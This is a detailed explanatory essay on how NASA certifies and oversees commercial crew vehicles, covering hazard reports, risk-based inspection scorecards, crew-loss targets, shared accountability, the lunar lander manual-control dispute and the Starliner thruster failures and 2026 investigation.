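| Suppliers | Limited insight | More insight than for commercial crew, less than for the Shuttle |
| Analyses of how each part could fail | Not a required delivery; engineers read what was available | Engineers review all of them |
| Failures and anomalies | One company struggled to trace problems to their root cause | Engineers look at every reported problem and go through the list weekly |

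The Antares accident showed that the gap in information about suppliers can be serious. Orbital sold NASA the flight, and Aerojet Rocketdyne supplied the engine, most of which Soviet engineers had designed decades earlier. NASA's reviewers found the relationship between the two American companies too loose. They recommended that when NASA helps pay for a new rocket, the contract should require a close partnership between the company selling the flights and the makers of the rocket's critical parts.

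Companies record broken parts, failed tests and repairs in problem-reporting databases. Kennedy wants NASA and the company to agree early whether NASA's engineers can see every entry or only those the company passes on, and whether any repairs need NASA's approval. If the company filters the entries, NASA may hear about a dramatic failure but miss a small fault that keeps recurring. NASA made a similar mistake internally before the Challenger accident, when the Marshall center's monthly problem reports did not reach the next level of Shuttle management.

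After a failure, NASA may also want to continue an investigation that the company considers finished. Kennedy writes that one of the two crew companies, which the paper does not name, would correct the most probable causes of a problem without finding the root cause. This can be reasonable when the evidence has burned up or sunk, but it may leave the real cause in place, and Kennedy considers that too great a risk for a crewed vehicle.

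NASA took a larger part in the investigation after Starliner's first test flight, an uncrewed mission in December 2019. A coding error had set the capsule's clock wrong. NASA and Boeing then checked the software for other phases of the flight and found another fault, in the sequence for separating the capsule from its service module. They corrected it before the separation.

NASA could not always share the information it obtained. Its public summary of the Antares accident leaves out details of the pump's design and the exact location of the machining defect because they were proprietary. SpaceQ (2026) reported that the 300-page Starliner investigation was also published with redactions, which NASA attributed to contractors' requests and export controls.

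Secrecy caused problems inside NASA too. The Antares reviewers suspected that the proprietary status of rocket data was "an artificial barrier to communications". They recommended that the station program share more of its information about designs and anomalies with the NASA staff who assessed the rockets, as far as the cargo contract allowed.

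## How NASA certified a spacecraft it did not design

NASA's 2014 contracts with Boeing and SpaceX gave it approval rights over their work that it had lacked under the Space Act Agreements. NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2022) lists the items that needed approval, including the companies' test plans, hazard reports, and verification closure notices. Each notice offered proof that the vehicle met one requirement. These approvals count as oversight under the plan.

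### One requirement

According to GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), NASA required, among other things, that the crew be able to escape from a failing rocket and that the capsule stay under sufficient control during the escape. Each company decided which engines to use for the escape and how to steer the capsule.

NASA assigned every requirement to an office and made one person in that office its owner. The owner consulted engineers and safety staff and followed the company's work until NASA was ready to close the requirement.

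The company proposed how it would prove that its design worked, and NASA had to approve the proposal. NASA accepts four kinds of proof. A test measures performance with special equipment, while an analysis relies on calculations, simulations or earlier test data. A demonstration shows that people can do something, such as climb out of the hatch. An inspection checks drawings and data. Nobody can test an escape at every speed and altitude, so much of the proof has to come from analysis. Boeing found that its capsule might tumble in some escapes, so it ran extensive wind tunnel tests and planned to fire a capsule off the launch pad.

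NASA decided how closely to follow the company's work. For a low-risk requirement, its staff might only attend tests and read documents. If the design was new, or the company had little experience with that kind of system, they might run an analysis with the company or build their own model to check the company's results. An independent check required more detailed data from the company.

When the company thought it had enough evidence, it submitted a closure notice. The owner then took a recommendation to a NASA board and explained the reasons for it and any remaining risk. A good owner could draw on everything NASA's staff had learned along the way, and so did not have to rely on the company's summary.

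If NASA rejected the notice, the company could find better evidence, change the design or ask for relief from the requirement. NASA's *Crew Transportation Technical Management Processes* (2015) allows three kinds of relief. An exception is permanent. A deviation is temporary, and the company requests it in advance for a situation it expects. A waiver is also temporary but covers something unforeseen after NASA has approved the baseline system. In each case the company must assess the risk with and without the relief. A certified spacecraft therefore might not meet every requirement as NASA first wrote it.

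Each contract also let NASA order up to $150 million in special studies and tests to get more evidence. By April 2018, NASA had funded about $27 million of additional parachute testing at Boeing and $34 million at SpaceX.

The quality of the notices varied. Kennedy reports that some cited tests no NASA engineer had watched. The analyses also differed in detail, which made it hard to apply one standard across many technical fields.

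By March 2018, NASA had approved 30 of Boeing's 275 notices and seven of SpaceX's 278. Safety officials had to approve 89 of each company's notices, and had approved two from Boeing and none from SpaceX. Both companies were aiming for certification in early 2019, which left NASA less than a year to decide on the more than 500 notices that remained.

This paperwork often comes late. But the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent body that Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, called the remaining volume significant in a report carried by SpaceRef. It warned that NASA would probably need extra time whenever it found the evidence inadequate. The panel saw no sign that the program's leaders were putting the schedule ahead of safety. Still, rejecting a notice must be harder when hundreds more are waiting and each rejection could delay the launch.

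### One hazard report

While a closure notice concerns something the vehicle must do, a hazard report starts with something that could kill the crew and works back to the possible causes. *Commercial Crew Program and the Safety Technical Review Board* (Mullen, 2016), written after an internship with the NASA board that judged these reports, describes how they worked. There were hundreds, all with the same structure. Under each cause, the company listed its controls, such as a sensor, a backup part or a procedure. For each control, it listed verifications, meaning the tests, analyses or inspections that would show the control was sound.

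In an invented example, the hazard is propellant leaking from a thruster valve, and one possible cause is a damaged seal. The company's control is an installation procedure that protects the seal from scratches. Its verification is a leak test on every assembled valve.

The report goes through three phases. In phase one, the company identifies the hazard and explains how it is controlled. In phase two, NASA decides whether the controls are good enough and how to confirm that they work. In phase three, the company runs the tests and resubmits the report with the results. A chair from the program office leads the Safety Technical Review Board, with support from engineers, safety staff and flight operations staff. The board can approve the report or defer it. If the board defers it, the company must revise and resubmit it.

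Mullen's assignments give some idea of what the board worried about. In one, Mullen used the dimensions on part drawings to calculate what a supplier's test would have to detect to meet NASA's limit on leaks, then checked whether the planned test was sensitive enough. If a test isn't sensitive enough, a valve can pass it and still leak more than NASA allows.

Another assignment was to log every place where one report relied on information in another. Companies kept revising deferred reports, so a report might point to a control that had since changed or disappeared. Mullen spoke up at a couple of board meetings after finding references to information that was not there.

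### Why the reports forced design changes, and why so late

NASA could only comment at a design review, but it could reject a hazard report. Closure notices also needed NASA's approval, but they concerned whether the company had met a written requirement. With a hazard report, NASA could judge whether the company had done enough about a danger. This gave it a broad ground for refusal, which was close to a power to direct the company.

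The reports came late partly because a company cannot describe its controls in much detail before it has a design. The companies started their hazard reports under the small certification contracts of 2012, and NASA planned to finish phase two in early 2016. But in April 2018, when both companies were already building the spacecraft they meant to fly, NASA had approved 97 percent of Boeing's phase-two reports and 72 percent of SpaceX's.

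A late objection from NASA could cause a long delay. Boeing's capsule drops a forward heat shield during descent to free its parachutes, and the shield could then hit the capsule and damage the parachutes. Boeing's analysis indicated that contact could occur only if one of the two parachutes that pull the shield away failed, and that such contact would do no harm. NASA's independent analysis indicated that contact could occur even if both worked. If NASA found the risk unacceptable, Boeing would have to redesign the parachute system, which the program expected to take at least six months.

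NASA did sometimes insist on changes, as when it told SpaceX that turbine cracks in its rocket engines were an unacceptable risk for carrying people, and SpaceX changed the design. GAO does not link either case to a particular hazard report, so the cases are better evidence of the cost of late changes than of the board's effectiveness.

### Choosing what NASA would check

Workers could still fail to carry out properly a control that NASA had approved on paper. NASA's rules called for a government check on every feature where a departure from the requirements could cause a death.

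After Challenger, NASA required about 44,000 government inspection points each time it prepared a Shuttle for launch at Kennedy Space Center, according to Canfield. By the end of the program there were about 10,000. At each one, the contractor had to stop work, notify NASA and wait for its quality staff.

In 2013 NASA revised the rules so that a program could omit some of these checks if it had a documented risk analysis to justify doing so. The commercial crew program developed a procedure for this called risk-based assurance. It starts with an approved report on a hazard that could kill someone. A team of engineers, program representatives, and safety and quality staff takes each combination of cause, control and verification in turn and asks six yes-or-no questions:

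1. Has the program already identified a risk connected with this cause?
2. Does the program's statistical safety analysis identify a risk connected with it?
3. Is the design or process complicated or difficult?
4. Is it new, or fairly new, to the aerospace industry?
5. Does the company or its supplier lack experience of doing this successfully?
6. Does a specialist or quality engineer see a high risk that it will go wrong?

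If every answer is no, NASA assigns no check. If one answer is yes, the team may still stop there, but it must give its reasons. If two or more are yes, the item goes to a scorecard.

The team uses separate scorecards for design, manufacturing and operations, and an item can go on more than one. It rates most criteria from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk). For manufacturing, these criteria are the maturity and complexity of the process, the competence of the workers, the difficulty of verification, and the company's past performance. Each card also includes the likelihood of the cause, taken from the hazard report, and an expert rating, from 1 to 5, of the risk that the company will not carry out the control properly.

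The ratings produce a score of up to 100. A score of 60 or above makes a government check mandatory. Below 60, the team can still ask for a check, and must explain its decision if it doesn't. Quality engineers then choose one or more of four kinds of check.

| Check | What NASA's staff do |
|---|---|
| Record review | Read the company's records for proof that the work met the contract |
| Process witness | Watch the company do the work or run the test |
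| Product examination | Inspect, measure or test the item, or independently verify an analysis |
| Process audit | Confirm that a process gives consistent results and has not drifted |

The quality engineers also decide how often to make the check and when to reassess the risk. Whoever knows the subject best makes the check, whether they work in the program office, engineering or safety. NASA retires the check if the risk has fallen by the time it is reassessed, and may change the check if the risk has stayed the same or risen.

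### The seal on the scorecard

Suppose the supplier of the thruster seal has never made one like it, and a specialist doubts that the supplier's workers can install it without damaging it. That gives two yes answers, so the seal goes to the manufacturing scorecard. All the ratings below are invented.

| Criterion | Rating | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity | 2 | 3 |
| Complexity | 2 | 3 |
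| Competence of workers | 2 | 3 |
| Difficulty of verification | 3 | 3 |
| Past performance | 3 | 3 |
| Likelihood of the cause | 2 | 5 |
| Expert opinion | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 25 |

Canfield does not give the formula for turning ratings into a score, so this example uses a simple invented one. It sets the lowest possible total, 7, to 0 and the highest, 25, to 100. A total of 18 then gives (18 − 7) ÷ (25 − 7), or about 61 out of 100. NASA must check the seal.

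NASA might watch the leak tests on the first five valves and review the records for the rest. The company would have to tell NASA in advance when it planned to run the tests, but could proceed if no one from NASA came. After 20 valves without a leak, NASA might drop the check. If a valve leaked or the supplier changed its material, NASA might start examining the seals itself.

If the expert rating had been 3 instead of 4, the score would have been about 56, and NASA could have left the seal unchecked. The numbers make the team's reasoning easier to review, but many of them are still opinions.

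The procedure also depends on a complete hazard report. If the company never considered that heat from the thruster might make the seal swell, the report would not list that cause for the team to ask about. The question about a supplier's experience is also harder to answer when NASA knows little about the supplier, as often happened in commercial crew.

Canfield reported in 2016 that the procedure had greatly reduced the number of mandatory checks, though NASA was still approving phase-two hazard reports at the time. The reduction saved work but does not show whether NASA had kept the right checks. Companies still had to do their own inspections, and Kirkpatrick, in *The NASA Commercial Crew Program (CCP) Shared Assurance Model for Safety*, acknowledges that the approach shifts more responsibility to them.

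### The odds of losing a crew

NASA's contracts also required the system as a whole to keep the probability of a crew member's death or permanent disability no higher than 1 in 270. Engineers estimate this probability by modeling the ways a crew could be lost.

Debris in orbit had the biggest influence on the result. In 2014, after setting the requirement, NASA updated its debris model, which made the target harder to reach. The target was easier to reach if the analysis included precautions during the mission, such as using the space station's cameras to look for damage to the capsule. GAO found that NASA officials differed in the targets and assumptions they planned to use.

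| Who would assess it | Target | Debris model | Precautions counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency certification review | 1 in 150 | New | Yes |
| Commercial Crew Program office | 1 in 270 | Old | No |
| Contracting officer | 1 in 270 | New for SpaceX, old for Boeing | No |
| Program's chief safety officer | 1 in 200 | New | No |

A vehicle could therefore miss the program's target but meet the agency's. Boeing's vehicle could also do the reverse, because the program used the older debris model. The agency's target looks more lenient, but nobody could be sure without running both analyses.

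These differences are large enough to matter. NASA had ordered six regular missions from each company. If each mission carries an independent 1 in 270 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in six missions is about 2.2 percent. At 1 in 150, it is about 3.9 percent.

GAO recommended that the officials involved agree on how to determine the acceptable risk before certifying either vehicle. NASA partly agreed, replying that the program was accountable for meeting the figure of 1 in 270 and would request a waiver if a company could not meet it. GAO pointed out that this reply did not settle which debris model to use or whether to count the precautions.

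Officials also disagreed about what the number was for. A 2011 NASA safety memo treated 1 in 150 as a limit that, if exceeded, would start a review of whether to end the program. The program's manager thought the number worked best as a design tool, and it did influence the designs somewhat, since both companies added shielding against debris. Kennedy also favors using such estimates to compare risks, because a single figure is often the average of a very wide range.

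Early flights could not show whether a spacecraft met NASA's safety targets either. A spacecraft with a true risk of 1 in 50 per mission, far worse than any of those targets, would still have about an 89 percent chance of completing six missions safely. The risk estimate was useful for deciding where to add shielding, but it was weak evidence that a spacecraft was safe enough to fly.

### Certifying a design and clearing a flight

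NASA certified the spacecraft in stages. Before a test flight with astronauts, it held a design certification review, which recorded the design, the processes for building and operating the vehicle, and the conditions under which NASA's certification applied. After the flight tests, NASA held another review to determine whether the whole system met the program's requirements. Senior officials then decided whether to authorize the system for regular flights.

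Once NASA has certified a vehicle, the company is responsible for keeping it within the certified design. The company must bring changes to NASA and explain why they are acceptable. NASA can require a new certification if a change is significant, and can cancel the existing one if the risk is unacceptable.

The flight readiness reviews before each mission mostly take the certified design as given. This avoids repeating years of work, but a mistake that everyone missed during certification may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

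Some work is always unfinished at these reviews. NASA expects this for tasks that cannot be done until later in the launch preparations. If other unfinished work prevents a NASA office from giving its full endorsement, the office must file an exception that describes the risk. The official chairing the review decides whether to accept it, normally for that mission only.

### What the signatures mean

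Many people sign the flight readiness certificate, and each signs a differently worded statement. The table summarizes the main statements in NASA's plan for a launch.

| Who signs | What the signature vouches for | What it does not vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| The company's manager | The company followed its approved plans, met NASA's requirements and resolved every problem affecting certification with NASA | That there are no problems still to be discovered |
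| Manager of the Commercial Crew Program | NASA has approved all closure notices and hazard reports, as well as any departures from its requirements | That NASA's staff saw every test behind them |
| NASA's program offices and specialists | They have completed, or plan to complete, their reviews and have resolved all discrepancies | That every review is already finished |
| NASA's chief engineer | The vehicle meets the engineering requirements for flight safety, apart from approved departures, and the remaining risk is reasonable | That the mission will achieve its goals |
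| Head of space operations at NASA | The system is ready "as briefed", and NASA's crew may fly | That the briefing covered everything important |

In their statements, NASA's program offices also distinguish what NASA has approved from what it has only observed. They state that NASA has "reviewed and accepted" the results of tests on the finished vehicle, but they use "NASA Insight indicates" for the skills of the company's production workers and changes to its manufacturing processes. With the second wording, NASA is reporting what its staff have seen, so someone who has seen little could still sign honestly.

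Engineers' endorsements for commercial crew were narrower still. Kennedy explains that they covered only flight safety, and only the areas where engineers had reviewed data. The company and NASA's program managers were responsible for the mission's success. In principle, an engineer could endorse a capsule that seemed unlikely to dock with the station, as long as it could bring the crew home safely.

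## Who answers for a safety decision

Each signature on a flight readiness certificate covers only part of the decision to fly. NASA calls this division of responsibility "shared accountability". Under the commercial crew certification plan, which Kennedy quotes, the company is responsible for designing, developing, testing and evaluating its spacecraft, work that supports its claim to have met NASA's requirements. NASA is responsible for approving the evidence for that claim.

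This works well enough for mistakes that someone can find in the evidence. A company that reports a leak test it never ran is at fault. If a test report shows that a valve leaked and NASA approves the valve anyway, NASA has failed at its job, though the company still built a bad valve.

### Flaws that the evidence never showed

In the thruster seal example, the company's hazard report doesn't list the seal swelling in the heat as a cause. No test covers the swelling, and NASA approves a set of tests that the seal passed. The company answers for the design. Whether NASA answers for anything depends on what "approving the evidence" includes. On a narrow reading, NASA only had to check that the evidence matched the requirement, which it did, but on a broader reading it should also have asked whether the list of causes was complete.

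The broader reading fits NASA's practice better, because its safety board could defer a hazard report that it found inadequate. But that reading makes NASA answerable for foreseeing every danger in a design that the company knows much better.

NASA also helps decide what safety evidence will exist. SpaceX and Blue Origin are building landers to take NASA's astronauts to the Moon, and each must first land one without a crew. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026), NASA does not require these test landers to carry life-support equipment or airlocks. SpaceX's test lander can also omit the elevator that will take astronauts 115 feet down to the surface and back. NASA officials told the agency's inspector general that they had weighed risk, cost and schedule before leaving out the life support. If SpaceX omits the elevator from the test and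 it later jams on a slope, NASA will have agreed to a test flight that could not reveal the problem, even though SpaceX designed the elevator.

According to NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*, the companies must deliver landers that meet the requirements, but NASA is "ultimately responsible for ensuring crew safety". NASA therefore cannot share final responsibility for its astronauts, even when it shares the work of making a vehicle safe.

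### Endorsing a vehicle seen in part

Kennedy describes the difficulty of asking NASA's engineers to endorse the safety of a flight when they had no general power to approve the design's certification. The program gave most of that power to staff in its own office, who approved the companies' closure notices. Engineers approved some of the notices where they were in charge of the technical standard.

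This helps explain why they endorsed only flight safety, and only what they had reviewed. Senior managers may have expected more, because a June 2015 briefing to NASA headquarters had shown the agency holding a significant share of the accountability for mission success. Kennedy reports that the definition of shared accountability kept changing, and that technical staff struggled to work out what they were accountable for.

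A limited endorsement is honest, but it can mislead a manager who reads many of them, because a part that nobody reviewed has neither an endorsement nor an objection. Kennedy wants engineers' access to data to grow with their responsibility, and does not accept professional judgment as a substitute for data. An engineer's hunch may help decide what to investigate, but it is not enough to justify a flight.

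Kennedy also describes how NASA tends to take on more accountability as a launch approaches. Early in a program, managers can justify a small NASA team by saying that the company will answer for a given system. Closer to the flight, they reconsider and decide that NASA shares the risk. By then, there may be nobody at NASA who has followed the system closely. Kennedy advises settling early whom to hold accountable "when a bad day happens", even if the conversation is unpleasant.

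### What NASA gains and risks by sharing

The best argument for shared accountability is that NASA does not have enough experts to repeat the company's work. It lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22 percent of the total, according to GAO's *NASA* (2026), an annual review of the agency's major projects. Of the 36 projects, 25 reported effects from the losses. Under this arrangement, NASA can send its remaining specialists to the riskiest parts of a design. The company also cannot blame NASA for a bad part, as a contractor building to NASA's orders could, because it chose the part itself.

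The company and NASA may each become less careful because they expect the other to catch flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that a company working alone would catch 90 percent of dangerous flaws and miss 10 percent. An equally good and fully independent NASA review would cut the share missed to 1 percent. But if each side becomes less careful and catches only 70 percent, 9 percent get through, which is hardly better than the company working alone. If each catches only 60 percent, 16 percent get through, and the spacecraft is more dangerous than it would have been without the second check.

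Nobody knows the real figures. The example also makes NASA's review look better than it is by treating it as fully independent. The company produced much of the evidence NASA reviews, so NASA and the company will tend to miss the same flaws.

NASA's program office has a launch date to meet, just as the company does, so more careful reviewers would help but would not be enough. The official review of the launch failures of the late 1990s therefore called for a "third set of eyes" to check both the contractor and the government's own program office.

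### Technical authority

NASA set up something similar after losing a second Space Shuttle. Columbia broke up during re-entry on February 1, 2003, killing its crew. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external tank during launch and damaged the left wing, which let in the heat. The investigation board blamed NASA's management of the Shuttle program as much as the foam.

According to GAO's summary, the board found that people had trouble getting dissenting opinions up the organization's hierarchy. It also found that one person held roles both at a NASA center and in the program, which confused the lines of authority, and that some oversight staff worked inside the program and might have become too familiar with it to judge it well.

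The board recommended an independent technical authority responsible for technical requirements and any waivers of them. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A program manager who wanted to waive a requirement to save three months would then need the agreement of someone who did not benefit from the time saved.

NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety, and health and medicine, and all three have a role in commercial crew. Like the program manager, they do not own the company's design. They judge independently whether the program meets NASA's standards, so they mainly protect against NASA persuading itself to approve a flight. They can protect against the company's mistakes only as far as NASA's information allows.

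### One official with two jobs

In July 2018, GAO reported that the commercial crew program had not kept its independent safety authority separate from program management. The chief safety officer held that authority and also managed safety for the program. This official helped set priorities and assign staff within the program's budget and schedule, and also had to assess independently whether the results were good enough. The officer would endorse each spacecraft's certification recommendation twice, once in each role.

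The previous October, GAO had criticized a similar arrangement in the NASA division responsible for the Orion capsule and its rocket. By April 2018, NASA had separated the two engineering roles there but not the two safety roles.

Officials had several arguments for letting one person do both jobs in commercial crew:

- The safety officer's performance reviews, and reports as technical authority, did not go through the program's chain of command.
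- The companies designed the spacecraft, so the safety officer was already at some distance from the design.
- If a decision about cost or schedule created a conflict, the officer would talk it over with superiors outside the program.
- One person doing both jobs saved money and knew the subject better.

The point about performance reviews has some force, because people find it hard to overrule whoever decides their promotion. The point about distance from the design is weaker, because the board worried about people who had to protect a schedule, and an official can feel that pressure without having designed anything. Relying on the officer to notice and report a conflict is weaker still, since the officer may sincerely believe that a convenient decision is also safe.

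NASA's head of safety expressed great confidence in the person doing the two jobs but accepted that the jobs conflicted. NASA agreed to GAO's recommendation to separate them and expected to do so by the end of August 2018. GAO found that NASA could not be sure of independent advice on certification, though it did not show that the arrangement had led to a bad decision.

### The panel outside the program

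The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel is further removed from the pressure to launch. NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel; Meeting* (2025) describes its legal duties as reviewing, identifying, evaluating and advising on anything that can add to a program's risk. In practice, the panel can observe and comment but cannot stop a flight.

The panel's comments are influential because they are public. The panel meets NASA officials in private every quarter, then briefs the public on its findings. Since the Columbia accident, Congress has also required it to report each year on NASA's safety management and culture, and on whether NASA is following the Columbia board's recommendations.

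Three members of NASA's safety panel visited SpaceX's Starbase site in Texas in 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Estimates Significant Delays for Starship HLS*. They were impressed by how fast the company built and flew its rockets, but the panel warned that the lunar lander could be "years late" for a landing then planned for mid-2027. The panel also doubted that it was wise to land such a tall vehicle on uneven, badly lit ground.

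On February 25, 2026, the panel warned that NASA's plan for the first landing attempted too many things for the first time. Two days later, Isaacman announced an extra test flight in Earth orbit before any landing. *No Manual Control, No Rescue Plan, No Margin* (Turner, 2026) reports that SpaceX had privately told NASA the previous fall that it could not land a crew by June 2027. NASA would therefore have had to change the date even without the panel's warning, though the warning may have made it easier to change the plan as well.

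The panel also asked NASA to keep its technical authority strong and independent as it buys more from private companies, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*.

### Who decides how astronauts land on the Moon?

The lunar lander program is now testing this arrangement. NASA hired SpaceX in 2021 and Blue Origin in 2023 under fixed-price contracts. In March 2026, NASA's inspector general credited the contracts with controlling costs but described an unresolved dispute over SpaceX's lander, a version of its Starship (*NASA's Management of the Human Landing System Contracts*, IG-26-004).

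NASA requires that a crew be able to take manual control during every phase of a flight. SpaceX has promised to meet the requirement, but it disagrees with NASA about whether its design does so. NASA has been tracking the disagreement as a risk, and the inspector general reported that the risk was getting worse.

The Space Review's *The Mars Tax*, an essay critical of NASA's choice of Starship, cites the inspector general's point that astronauts used manual control on all six Apollo landings. If the automatic system picks a bad landing spot and the crew cannot intervene, they could die. But landing software has improved greatly since 1972, so the Apollo evidence is somewhat dated.

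SpaceX can point to its record with automated spacecraft. Starlust's *Moon landers for Artemis III* reports that Jessica Jensen, a SpaceX vice president, said the lander's design draws on years of crew and cargo missions to the space station. NASA has already waived its manual-control requirement for SpaceX once, for Crew Dragon. But Dragon had carried cargo for years before it carried people, and the inspector general noted that the lunar lander will have no comparable record. NASA agreed to study the Dragon waiver for lessons.

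SpaceX owns the design, so only SpaceX can put different controls in it. NASA can still decide whether its astronauts will fly on the lander. That gives it four ways to end the dispute:

| What NASA could do | What would follow |
|---|---|
| Refuse to certify the lander without better controls | SpaceX must change the design, or NASA must use another lander |
| Negotiate a more specific requirement | SpaceX may ask for more money and time |
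| Waive the requirement | NASA knowingly accepts the risk, and the waiver records it |
| Accept that the existing design complies | The crew flies with the same controls, and no waiver is necessary |

Formally, then, NASA makes the final decision. Turner argues that it still has limited leverage in such disputes. The Space Review attributes this to money, since Starship has cost more than $15 billion so far and NASA's original contract was worth $2.9 billion, less than a fifth of that. This probably makes SpaceX less willing to redesign the vehicle for one customer. It does not reduce NASA's right to refuse, which depends more on whether NASA has another lander to use. In October 2026, NASA was still considering both companies and planned to choose a lander based on testing, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

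Delay strengthens SpaceX's position. The inspector general wanted a solution before the critical design review, when a design is nearly final. After that, automation might be the only way to land, or SpaceX might have to make expensive late changes. The inspector general warned that SpaceX could then ask for a waiver to protect the schedule. The review was due in August 2026. In May, the inspector general's office still described NASA and SpaceX as disagreeing, in a passage that the space writer Leonard David quoted. No headline in NASA's lander news up to November 12 was about a settlement. SpaceX also has other urgent work on Starship. It still has to master refueling in orbit, Greenwood (2026) reported that month in *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*.

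A waiver would at least make it clear that SpaceX answers for the landing software and NASA answers for sending a crew who could not fully override it. Going by the Columbia board's advice, technical authorities with no schedule to protect should have a say in that decision. If NASA instead accepted SpaceX's reading of the requirement, the astronauts would have the same controls, but the record would show only that the lander complied.

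## What Starliner and Crew Dragon show about the model

Boeing and SpaceX developed their crew capsules under the same kind of contract, which gave NASA similar rights over each. NASA has certified only SpaceX's Crew Dragon. Boeing's Starliner lost some of its ability to steer while carrying two astronauts to the space station in 2024.

Critics have blamed NASA for knowing too little or for doing too little with what it knew, and Boeing for building a poor spacecraft. Each explanation suggests a different remedy. Which one is right depends on what NASA knew about each problem, what else it could have found out, and what it had the power to stop.

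### Two flights without a crew

Starliner first flew in December 2019 with nobody aboard. Its clock was wrong, so the software could not time the engine burn meant to put the capsule into its proper orbit. The thrusters fired far too much, used up propellant and left Starliner in the wrong orbit, unable to reach the station. Ten thrusters went out of service, according to *Message from Jared Isaacman*, the NASA administrator's February 2026 letter to staff.

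NASA might have caught the clock error before launch, since its engineers and Boeing's found the second software fault in time once they had a reason to look. Afterward NASA classified the flight as a "high visibility close call". By this point it had plenty of authority and was trying to learn more. It said it would independently assess Boeing's repair plan before deciding whether the company had to repeat the test, and it planned to interview Boeing employees, from senior managers to technicians, about safety at the company.

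The thruster failures turned out to matter more than the clock error. Engineers qualify a part by testing it under the harshest conditions they expect it to meet. Tests before the 2019 flight had shown that Starliner's thrusters might get hotter than they had been qualified for, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*, which quotes extensively from the investigation NASA published in 2026.

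Boeing tried to repeat the flight in August 2021. During a countdown test, 13 of the 24 valves for the oxidizer, the chemical that burns with the fuel, stuck shut. Boeing replaced the whole service module, the section that carries many of the thrusters and separates from the capsule before landing. Starliner launched in May 2022 and reached the station, but three more thrusters failed during the mission.

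NASA now had evidence from two flights that the thrusters were unreliable. Isaacman complained that investigators often fixed only the immediate cause of a failure, or accepted the failure as an unexplained anomaly. Sometimes they got even the immediate cause wrong. Kennedy had described a similar habit at one of the two crew companies in 2018, before either had flown a crew capsule in orbit. NASA had good information about which thrusters had failed but poor information about why, and it could not judge whether the next flight would be safe without knowing why.

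### The decision to launch a crew

Before Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams lifted off on Starliner on June 5, 2024, NASA accepted the risk of thruster problems "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", in the investigators' words. It therefore misjudged how serious the danger was, knowing that the thrusters might overheat but not what would happen if they did.

NASA also knew about leaks of helium, the gas that pushes propellant toward the thrusters, and some had appeared before launch. In flight, seven of the service module's eight helium manifolds leaked, as SpaceQ reported from the investigation. The most probable cause was oxidizer damage to the seals, some of which also fitted badly.

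Another discovery is harder to explain. NASA required the system for the deorbit burn, which brings the capsule down from orbit, to keep working after any two failures, but Starliner's could not. The flaw dated from early in development, yet nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed flight.

NASA had all the rights it needed to find this flaw, and Boeing had to prove that it had met a written standard. NASA's safety board had approved nearly all of Boeing's second-phase hazard reports by April 2018. Reviewers at NASA and Boeing probably relied on the same mistaken analysis, which is the weakness of any check that starts from the company's own paperwork. It is also possible, though less likely, that the relevant report was among the few not yet approved.

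By the summer of 2024, the Starliner program had also spent years expecting to launch soon. Over a five-year period, it spent 41 months within six months of a scheduled launch date. Isaacman counted more than thirty scheduled launch attempts and blamed them for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". A team that expects to fly within six months has little reason to begin a long program of thruster tests, even if there later proves to be time for one.

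NASA still had the right to refuse. It could have kept the astronauts on the ground until Boeing qualified the thrusters for the heat.

### Five thrusters near the station

As Starliner approached the station, five thrusters in the service module stopped working. Starliner could no longer move forward, and the crew had less control over its pitch and yaw, so it could not dock.

The crew and ground controllers recovered four of the five thrusters, and Starliner docked. The investigators approved of the decision to keep going. Backing away for another attempt, or returning straight to Earth, might have made the thrusters worse and put the astronauts in more danger.

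The investigators thought that some of the oxidizer had probably vaporized on its way to the thrusters. In the valves, Teflon parts called poppets had bulged and restricted the flow. Frequent firing commands from the guidance system added to the strain. This closely resembles the invented example of a thruster seal that swells in the heat, except that Boeing's engineers had seen warning signs in their own tests.

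### The empty return

NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing about whether Wilmore and Williams should come home on Starliner. The investigators' interviews describe a badly run debate. Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case one decided the crew's return. Engineers said they had too little time to study the data. One person recalled "yelling in meetings", and another compared arguing against the prevailing view to "pushing a rock uphill".

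Some participants felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. The cause of the failures was still unknown, so nobody could prove either, and whoever had the burden of proof was likely to lose. Staff outside Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program had the least reason to defend Starliner, but Scientific American reported that they felt excluded.

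NASA nevertheless decided not to return the crew in Boeing's Starliner, which left the station without them in September 2024 and landed safely in New Mexico. On the way down, a thruster in the crew module failed, probably because leftover propellant had reacted with carbon dioxide to form a corrosive acid. That left a single thruster to control rotation around one axis. The investigators concluded that anyone aboard would have died if it had failed too.

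NASA's decision to send Starliner home empty was a plain case of oversight, and it worked even though NASA still did not understand the thrusters. NASA was able to make that decision because Crew Dragon was already flying regularly. The astronauts had to spend several more months in orbit, but they still had a way home. NASA's wish for two working spacecraft, rather than Crew Dragon alone, had earlier encouraged it to launch Starliner too soon.

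### The 2026 investigation

The Commercial Crew Program at first investigated itself. In February 2025 NASA appointed an independent team, which finished its work that November. NASA published the team's report on February 19, 2026. Many of the technical details are redacted, but the section on organization has fewer redactions. That section draws on 66 interviews with people ranging from senior managers to line engineers.

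The team made 61 recommendations, covering repairs to the spacecraft as well as changes to how NASA manages its programs. It named three root causes, none of them a broken part:

- NASA's hands-off approach at the start left it without enough data and knowledge about the spacecraft.
- Boeing's systems engineering, the work of making all the parts function together, was inadequate and let the thrusters operate outside their qualified limits.
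- The program's culture favored having two successful providers, which led NASA to accept more risk.

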